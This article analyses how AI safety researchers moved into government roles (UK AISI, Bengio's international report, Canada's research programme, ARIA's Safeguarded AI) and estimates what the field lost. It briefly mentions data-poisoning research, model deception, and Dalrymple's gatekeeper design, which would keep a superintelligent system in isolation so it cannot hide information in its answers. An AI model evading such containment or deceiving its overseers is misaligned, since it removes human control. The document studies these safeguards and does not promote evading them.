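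Joint research lets the institute's staff keep working with universities. ML Anthology's page *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists *ContextBench*, a 2026 paper with five coauthors on finding inputs that trigger a chosen feature or behaviour. The Red Team worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. UK AISI presented ten papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

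Apart from the Alignment Project, most of the institute's grants paid for other kinds of safety research. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 each for projects on systemic safety, which means protecting society from AI's wider effects. It announced 20 winners the following April, so the grants totalled at most £4 million if none exceeded that limit. It also paid the research group Epoch AI to interview researchers about how soon AI might automate their work.

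Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* (November 2024) described a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities and an open call for collaborators on safeguards, evaluation methods and safety cases. These schemes brought more people into AI safety, but mostly to measure risks or limit the damage.

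## Government roles that left room for research

Most of the UK institute's junior recruits took staff jobs and worked on what the institute needed. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the EU, has hired from the same field, including David Matolcsi from ARC. He had not led ARC's agenda, so his move is weak evidence about what happens when a senior researcher leaves.

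Other public roles let senior people keep doing or directing research. Yarin Gal kept his Oxford group while working part-time for the UK institute, and Paul Christiano now works one day a week for the US centre. The roles in the table left more room for research, because the holder either stayed based at a university or spent the whole term on his own research agenda.

| Holder and role | Dates | Time | Public money | Latest state |
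|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report | From November 2023 | Alongside his professorship in Montreal | £920,000 in contracts to Mila, his institute | Second full report published in February 2026 |
| Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, co-directors of Canada's AI safety research programme | From December 2024 | Alongside their university posts | C$27 million | Both still in post in January 2026 |
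| David Dalrymple, programme director at ARIA, a UK research funding agency | Mid-2023 to spring 2026 | A fixed term away from his usual work | £59 million | Now an adviser; the programme runs to the end of 2027 |

### Bengio's international report

The British government commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, on the last day of the Bletchley summit to chair a report on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, according to its *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

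Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) compares the project to the UN's climate panel, whose authors summarise existing research rather than carry out their own. The first full report involved 96 experts. More than 100 contributed to the second, and Bengio writes in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that they had full discretion over its content.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out his duties in a procurement notice, *International Resource* (2025). He decided the report's final scope, chose the writers and senior advisers, managed the drafting, reviewed the text, and promoted the report to policymakers and the media. The notice does not list his working hours.

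This is a lot of work for someone with a research group, but other people did much of it. The report's secretariat was based in the UK institute, and DSIT paid Mila to find and employ the writers, designers and proofreaders. The first contract, described in DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), was worth £200,000 and covered the interim and first full reports. The second ran for ten months and was worth £720,000, about 1% of the institute's annual funding. DSIT awarded both without competition, the second partly because it wanted the writers to be accountable to Bengio.

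Less senior researchers therefore bore some of the loss of research time. Sören Mindermann, the first report's scientific lead (SCAI, *Sören Mindermann*, 2025), worked at Mila under Bengio's supervision and had done his doctorate under Gal. His own research included honesty in language models, and he presumably had less time for it while the report was in progress.

Bengio started a new research nonprofit, LawZero, while he was chair of the International AI Safety Report. In January 2025 he was still Mila's scientific director. By November, when the report's second interim update came out, he had become an adviser to Mila and the scientific director of LawZero. Giving up the leadership of Mila must have freed some time, but he could hardly have launched LawZero if the report had taken most of his week.

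His public duties have since grown. He chairs a Canadian government advisory group on safe and secure AI, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. He and the journalist Maria Ressa also co-chaired a UN scientific panel that published its first report on AI in July 2026. Together, these roles could take as much of his time as a government job.

### Canada's research programme

Canada announced its AI safety institute (CAISI) in November 2024. A month later, the research organisation CIFAR named two professors to run the institute's research programme (Brooks, 2024, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*). The US centre adopted the same abbreviation in 2025, but the two bodies are separate.

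Papernot studies the security and privacy of machine learning at the University of Toronto, and Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal. Neither was known for alignment research in the narrow sense, so their appointments did not directly draw anyone away from it. Their case is useful because another government could offer the same arrangement to an alignment researcher.

The co-directors provide scientific leadership, and a council of researchers and representatives of Canadian research bodies advises CIFAR. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the co-directors decided to start with known and emerging risks and leave the possible threat to human survival for later. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use and other environmental effects, to save money for safety.

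The first grants were small. The Logic reported that CIFAR would fund up to six projects with up to $100,000 each, or at most $600,000 in total, about 2% of the programme's budget. The UK's Alignment Project gave an average of about £450,000 per project. A Canadian grant might pay a junior researcher for about a year, enough to test an idea but not to build a group.

Few of the funded projects are about alignment. One team is building a tool to detect foreign interference, and others are studying how models memorise private information and how to make autonomous chemistry laboratories safe. But CKOM also lists work on aligning AI with human values and a project, led by Bengio, on the hidden reasons for language models' decisions. Bengio's project is close to a central problem in alignment, because a model's explanation of its decision doesn't protect against deception if the real reason was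 different.

Directors who stay at universities belong to the community they fund. Régis, for instance, is affiliated with Mila, which Bengio founded. Canada has few AI safety specialists, so it could hardly avoid such overlaps without appointing directors who know the field less well.

### Dalrymple's agenda

Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, was a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA gives each director a budget and a fixed term, typically three years with a possible two-year extension. Directors step away from their usual work, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, wrote the first version of his agenda in 2022. He brought it into government, whereas Irving and Christiano left theirs to other people.

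Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, started from the same weakness of testing that worries Krueger and ARC. He wanted a guarantee for every plausible situation in which the system might operate, and proposed to get it from three things:

1. A **world model**, which is a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI system will affect. It gives the possible states and the rules by which they change, in a form that human experts can audit.
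2. A **safety specification**, which defines harm precisely and limits how likely it may be. It might require, for example, that the system has less than a certain chance of injuring someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing.
3. A **proof certificate**, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. An AI system may need an enormous search to find the proof, but a simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the system that found it.

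Dalrymple called the arrangement a gatekeeper. It would let an AI system act only within the proven limits, and a more cautious backup controller would take over whenever the proof failed.

A toy example shows how a short certificate can cover infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose an AI system manages a stockpile of medicine. In the world model, the stockpile grows by one unit each week with probability 3/4 and shrinks by one with probability 1/4. The specification requires the chance of ever running out to be below 1 in 10,000.

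The AI system provides a risk score of (1/3)ⁿ, where n is the number of units left. The score is 1 when the stockpile is empty. Its average value a week later is ¾(1/3)ⁿ⁺¹ + ¼(1/3)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the present score, (1/3)ⁿ. If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. Starting with ten units, the chance of ever running out is therefore at most (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The checker has to verify only a line of algebra to establish this bound for all future weeks. Researchers call such a score a supermartingale, and it is one of several types of certificate that Dalrymple hoped to combine in a single language.

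### The trouble with world models

The main objection to this plan is that the proof is only as good as the world model. Nathan Labenz raised this with Dalrymple in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz said he did not know whether to trust the model, so he seemed to be moving his uncertainty from one place to another.

If the stockpile really shrinks in 40% of weeks, the true chance of running out is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. This is roughly 1,000 times the proven limit, although the proof contains no mistake.

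Dalrymple's design deals with part of this problem, because modellers can give the world model a range of probabilities when nobody knows the exact number. If the stockpile's chance of shrinking is at most 40%, a valid certificate limits the chance of it running out to 1.7%. Allowing for more uncertainty weakens that guarantee, and if the range extends to 50%, no useful limit exists, because a stockpile that is equally likely to grow or shrink will eventually run out.

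In the interview, he replied that good scientific theories are fairly simple and that physicists have tested them far beyond the conditions that matter for infrastructure. He also said people often confuse a world model with a simulator. A world model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though nobody could use it to forecast the weather 15 years ahead. Even so, he thought thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, would have to audit the models.

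This is a good answer for power grids and aircraft, whose physics engineers understand well. It is weaker for supply chains and epidemics, also on his list of possible applications, because they depend on how people behave. Panic buying could empty the stockpile in a week, and there is no simple law for predicting when people will panic. Dalrymple recognised some of these limits from the start and wanted the first applications to be in fields with settled science, where small errors in the starting conditions would not ruin a prediction.

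Dalrymple estimates that the strictest version of his method could apply only to tasks that produce 5 to 12% of GDP. In that version, people would keep a superintelligent system in secure isolation and ask it only questions with one provably best answer, so that it could not hide anything in its choice of answer.

### How the programme changed

Rapid AI progress changed the programme before anyone could find out whether the world models would be good enough. ARIA had planned to pay one team to adapt frontier models for writing world models and proofs. The team would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025).

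ARIA cancelled the competition that autumn. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop, and Dalrymple quickly agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team, about 30% of the programme's budget, into tools for modelling and proof.

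ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, though it let the existing projects finish. The main focus is now cybersecurity. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to test such components by attacking them.

The plan's political premise had also failed. Dalrymple had hoped that if the method worked, governments would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought this could be rational for them if the method was ready in under 15 years and offered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. By 2026 he believed such an agreement was out of reach, partly because China was working to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines and so had less reason to slow down. In the revised plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, his successor, Ammann,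 also judges timely international consensus less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to test the method, because a program's code already describes exactly what the program does. People still have to specify what it should do, and the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, but there is much less of the world to model. An earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by experts, even on a crewed helicopter. The proofs took a lot of work, which grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce it.

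The change also moved the programme further from alignment. A proof that a firewall is secure does not show what aims the AI system that wrote it has. Ammann acknowledges that how much help her teams can get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

So far, public money has mostly paid for theory. In the interview, Dalrymple said a thesis of several hundred pages on world modelling was due in September 2026, and that programmers had begun work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as people or AI systems build them together. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. That is a modest return on £59 million if judged by what people can use today, though Dalrymple always described the programme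 as long-term research. In 2022 he expected his agenda to take 5 to 10 years, and by his account the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy thought 30 to 60 years more likely.

### Dalrymple's successor

Nora Ammann took over as programme director in the spring of 2026. She had worked on the programme since before its launch, and ARIA says she had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple. ARIA expects its programmes to outlast their first directors, so it had more reason than ARC to prepare for a handover.

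Ammann's own move did take a leader away from AI safety research. She had co-founded PIBBSS, a research nonprofit now called Principles of Intelligence, and led it since 2021. When she joined ARIA, two colleagues took over the leadership and she joined the board, as she explained at the time in *New executive team and board*. She has kept up some mentoring, according to MATS's *Nora Ammann*.

Dalrymple is still a technical adviser to the programme, but his main interest has changed. In April 2026 he started his own alignment initiative, which aims to develop wisdom in AI systems and relies much less on containing them. He had already changed his mind while he was director. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue from that January between Vals and Dalrymple (davidad), discusses his view that AI development would probably lead to systems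 with good values. He still called a 5 to 8% risk of disaster unacceptable. In a later interview he put the risk below 5%.

His evidence comes largely from long conversations with AI models, and he admits he cannot pass it on to anyone. A model that has only learned to sound wise might give the same answers, so the conversations are a weak basis for a large change of strategy. Ammann's programme does not depend on his being right, since verified software is useful whether or not the AI systems that write it have good values.

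## How much of the technical field moved into government

Only a few researchers, including Irving and Christiano, moved into government, but their field was small too. Nobody keeps a register of its members, so its size can only be estimated, and estimates depend on who is counted. Most estimates are for technical AI safety, which includes evaluation and interpretability as well as alignment research.

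### How large the field is

| Date | Estimate | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 to 200, and about 150, in two online posts | People working full-time on technical AI safety |
| 2022 | About 300 | Technical AI safety researchers |
| December 2022 | About 300, out of a total of 400 | Technical researchers working to reduce existential risk from AI |
| September 2025 | About 600 | Technical staff at 70 organisations |
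| February 2026 | A few thousand | Everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI |

The second figure comes from *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which counted researchers doing either machine learning experiments or conceptual work, such as ARC's on eliciting latent knowledge. The third comes from 80,000 Hours, which took the geometric mean of three separate estimates of technical staff (∛(196 × 267 × 580) ≈ 312). An ordinary average would have given 348, because it is more affected by one high estimate. The two results agree, but they are not fully independent, because the 2022 post's author also supplied the data for one of the three estimates.

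The same author updated the count in September 2025. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, staff profiles and publications and guessed how many full-time equivalents at each worked on safety. He arrived at about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Part of the apparent doubling since 2022 comes from organisations that the first count had missed. He estimated that technical staff grew 21% a year, but he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow.

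The figure of 600 is probably also too low. The count listed 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. He also pointed out that the count left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. Another reader noticed that the author kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

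There seems to be no comparable count of technical staff for 2026. If growth continued at 21%, the 600 would grow to about 750 by the end of the year. The "few thousand" in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* includes people who work on governance, so it does not show a sudden jump in technical staff.

A broader definition of alignment would change these figures far more than another year of growth would. A 2023 survey of research agendas estimated that about 1,000 people were working on ordinary methods for making models follow instructions, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many of them were improving a commercial product, and none of the estimates for 2022 seems to include them.

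### The institutes' share of technical staff

The 2025 count includes 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, about 8% of the field's 600. The institute claims more than 100. Using 100 raises the field's total to 650 and the institute's share to about 15%. If the count also missed half of the staff at other organisations, they had 1,100 people instead of 550, and the institute's share falls back to about 8% (100/1,200).

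The count lists 10 people at the US centre, all under governance. Treating all of them as technical would raise the 15% only to about 17%.

The UK institute's share was smaller in February 2024, when it had 23 technical researchers. If the field has grown 21% a year since then, it would have had roughly 440 people at the time, and the institute would have employed about 5% of them.

These percentages measure the share of the field that works in government, which is larger than the share that moved there. The institute has hired from industry and universities as well as safety organisations, and it made the field bigger by hiring some people who would probably never have worked on AI safety otherwise.

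The institute's share of alignment research in the narrow sense must also be much lower, because its Alignment Team was only one of many teams. Its share of evaluation is far higher. The count includes three specialist evaluation organisations: the institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. By this count, the British government employed half of their combined staff.

### The share of research leaders

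Government took a larger share of the people who were leading alignment research. How much larger depends on who counts as a leader, so it helps to start with names. These twelve people headed an alignment group in 2023:

- at companies, Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Jan Leike (OpenAI) and Chris Olah (Anthropic)
- at nonprofits, Paul Christiano (ARC), Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) and Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety)
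- at universities, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley), Sam Bowman (NYU) and David Krueger (Cambridge)

Two of the 12, Irving and Christiano, left to work in government (17%). Counting Krueger's six months as a consultant would make it three (25%).

The list leaves out people who have small groups or their own research agendas. Thirteen of them appear in the 2023 survey: Owain Evans, Marius Hobbhahn, Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth, David Dalrymple, Jan Kulveit, Jesse Hoogland, Steven Byrnes, Stuart Armstrong, Connor Leahy, Vincent Conitzer, Alex Turner and Tom Everitt. Someone else would choose a slightly different thirteen. The longest list comes from naming one leader for each of the roughly 50 lines of work in the survey, some of which overlap.

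| List of leaders in 2023 | Irving and Christiano only | Everyone on the list who took a public post |
|---|---|---|
| 12 heads of groups | 17% | 25% (with Krueger) |
| 25 leaders of groups or agendas | 8% | 16% (with Krueger and Dalrymple) |
| About 50 lines of work, one leader each | 4% | 8% (with Krueger and Dalrymple) |

The last column overstates the departures, because Krueger kept his research group and Dalrymple took his agenda with him. On the longest list, the share of leaders who left is no higher than the institutes' share of staff, but many entries had only one or two people working on them. Irving and Christiano ran larger programmes that other people had joined, and the shorter lists are a better guide to how many such programmes lost their leader.

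The share is high on the short lists partly because a new research organisation needs directors before it needs a large staff, and the UK institute looked for people who had already led research to fill those posts. Most of the 600 were working on an agenda that somebody else had chosen. The lists are also so short that one person changes the share considerably. If Christiano had stayed at ARC, the share for the twelve would have been 8%.

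The second calculation matters more for agenda leadership. A field of 600 people that grows by 21% a year gains about 125 people, enough to replace 50 departing staff in five months. It also has plenty of applicants. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical safety fellowships in 2026. Leaders are much harder to replace, and their number limits how many newcomers the field can use.

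In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality drops, so organisations with money to spend still turn promising people away and hire those who need little supervision. When a leader moves into government, the organisation they leave may therefore lose several junior places too. The interviews were not a quantitative study, and MATS seeks donations for its training programme, but Resolution's founders reported the same shortage in 2026.

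### Estimating what one departure costs

Even a share of leaders does not show how much research the field lost. That depends on the counterfactual loss, which is what the person would have produced by staying, less what successors produced in their place and less the relevant technical work they did in government:

L = P − S − G

P includes mentoring and the choice of problems as well as papers. S should include only what successors added because of the vacancy, minus the value of any other alignment project they gave up to take over. G is hard to define because it depends on how much an evaluation is worth to someone who cares about alignment.

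The table describes a hypothetical research leader who spends two years in government. All its figures are in leader-years, where one leader-year is what an experienced leader achieves in a year of full-time alignment work.

| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost | 2 years | 2.5 years, including 6 months to rebuild a team |
| Share of that time the person would have spent on alignment | 60% | 90% |
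| Own research and leadership | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| Work by newcomers who needed this mentor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total if the person had stayed (P) | 1.2 | 2.75 |
| Replaced by successors (S) | 70%, or 0.84 | 20%, or 0.55 |
| Alignment work in government (G) | 20% of 2 years, or 0.4 | 5% of 2 years, or 0.1 |
| **Counterfactual loss (L)** | **−0.04, or about zero** | **2.1** |

All the inputs are invented, although 20% is also Irving's rough figure for the share of his technical advice that was about alignment by the end. The loss ranges from zero to slightly more than the two years the person spent in government. It can exceed the time away because a mentor's absence also affects other people and a team takes time to rebuild.

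The assumption about successors matters most. Changing it from 20% to 70% in the high case, with everything else unchanged, cuts the loss from 2.1 to about 0.7. The continued work at ARC and on debate at DeepMind suggests that successors can do a lot if the leader has trained them for years. Such people are harder to find quickly. Some of the people MATS interviewed said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

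The loss also depends on the definition of G. If evaluation is worth half as much to alignment as direct research, the other 95% of the person's time in government adds 0.95 leader-years, and the loss in the high case falls to 1.15. Someone like Krueger, who thinks tests give false assurance, would count that time as adding nothing. Neither estimate includes the benefit of better government decisions, which is usually the main reason researchers join government.

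The method also weights every year equally. If AI is advancing quickly, two years of alignment research from 2024 may be more valuable than two years from 2026, because other people have longer to build on the results. But researchers in 2026 have better models to experiment on and more money.

### Why paper counts mislead

Comparing the number of papers before and after a departure is a poor way to measure its effect, because publications have grown much faster than the workforce. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers accepted at major conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. Growing at 21% a year, the staff of safety organisations would have increased only 2.6-fold over the same period. If Irving and Christiano had each published five more conference papers in 2025, the total would have risen by less than 1%.

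Most of the new papers come from outside specialist safety organisations. In a separate count of safety papers at three large machine learning conferences, 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 involved such an organisation or a funder of safety research, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The total number of safety papers could keep rising even if every leader on the list of twelve had stopped work.

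Conferences also publish very little on some of the relevant subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 in the same count, nine were mainly about control, five about model organisms, Cooper Stickland's subject, and 657 about interpretability. Researchers often publish work on newer subjects as reports or forum posts instead, so the field could lose its leading control researcher without any visible change in the conference totals.

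An organization's paper count depends on how credit is assigned. Google DeepMind led 42 of the 2,328 papers but had at least one author on 107. Both counts may leave out someone who only advised on the work. Publication delays also complicate the counts, as with ARC's papers in 2024.

### Arguments about sending leaders into government

Irving justified his move by arguing that policy had even fewer senior technical people than safety research. His argument relies on diminishing returns. If a government has two such advisers, a third increases the supply by half, whereas losing one of twelve research leaders reduces their number by 8%. But these percentages don't show whether the gain to government outweighs the loss to research. A third adviser achieves little if ministers ignore all three, and the research leader who leaves may be the only person pursuing a promising idea.

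The MATS interviews offer some support for Irving. People hiring for governance roles said they most lacked people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not understand which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and they could not learn most of it by reading. But famous alignment researchers start with the same gap and have to spend part of a two-year post learning how government works, which makes short appointments less valuable and a later return to government more valuable. MATS did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so this finding is weaker than the one about mentors.

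The main counterargument is that early-stage research depends on very few people and is hard to restart. Christiano's view that the field undervalues such work implies that a headcount understates the importance of each person doing it. Commenting on its findings, MATS says most organisations start with one person who has a new agenda, which everyone else carries out. It thinks producing more people who can set agendas may be worth more than adding staff to existing agendas. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. If they are right, losing a research leader is becoming more harmful, although AI could also help a small remaining team do more.

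Yet agendas in this field often end without government involvement, and losing a leader does less harm to an agenda that would have ended within a year or two anyway. The 2023 survey's lead author wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. The 2025 count lists three closures in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical programme, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Bowman's group at NYU. Together they had about 25 technical staff, half the count's figure for the UK institute.

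That high turnover may partly result from having so few leaders, though. If a line of research ends because its only champion has moved on, nobody has shown that the idea was wrong. Anyone trying to revive it five years later has to reconstruct what the first group knew, and much of that may never have been written down, as Matolcsi found at ARC.

### Moves to companies

Fewer researchers may be moving to government than to AI companies, which pay far more. The 2025 count lists 90 technical safety staff at four companies (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta) and 50 at the institute. Readers thought the company figures were low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. But if the institute's own figure of 100 is right, it has about as many technical staff as the count lists at all four companies combined.

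These figures show where people work but not where they came from. Nobody seems to have published a count of moves from independent research into companies and into government. The closest data come from MATS, which had trained more than 450 researchers by the time it recruited for its ninth programme. It says more than 200 of its alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute and several nonprofits, but it does not give a number for each employer.

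Companies already employed four of the twelve leaders in 2023, including Irving, so his move took a leader from a company. Bowman has since joined Anthropic, and Leike went there from OpenAI. Companies have clearly hired many senior researchers, but this list is too short to conclude that they hired more than government did after 2023.

The two kinds of move also affect alignment research differently. Leike and Bowman could continue their research at Anthropic, with more computing power, whereas Christiano's government job was to test models. The formula above would give a much smaller loss for a leader who joins a company's alignment team than for one who becomes an evaluator. It would not account for Irving's worries about doing safety work inside companies.

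The loss is larger when a company hires someone trained in safety to do other work. One attempt to trace the alumni of several safety fellowships found about 30 people, or 4.5%, at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. That is comparable to the UK institute's whole research staff in early 2024.
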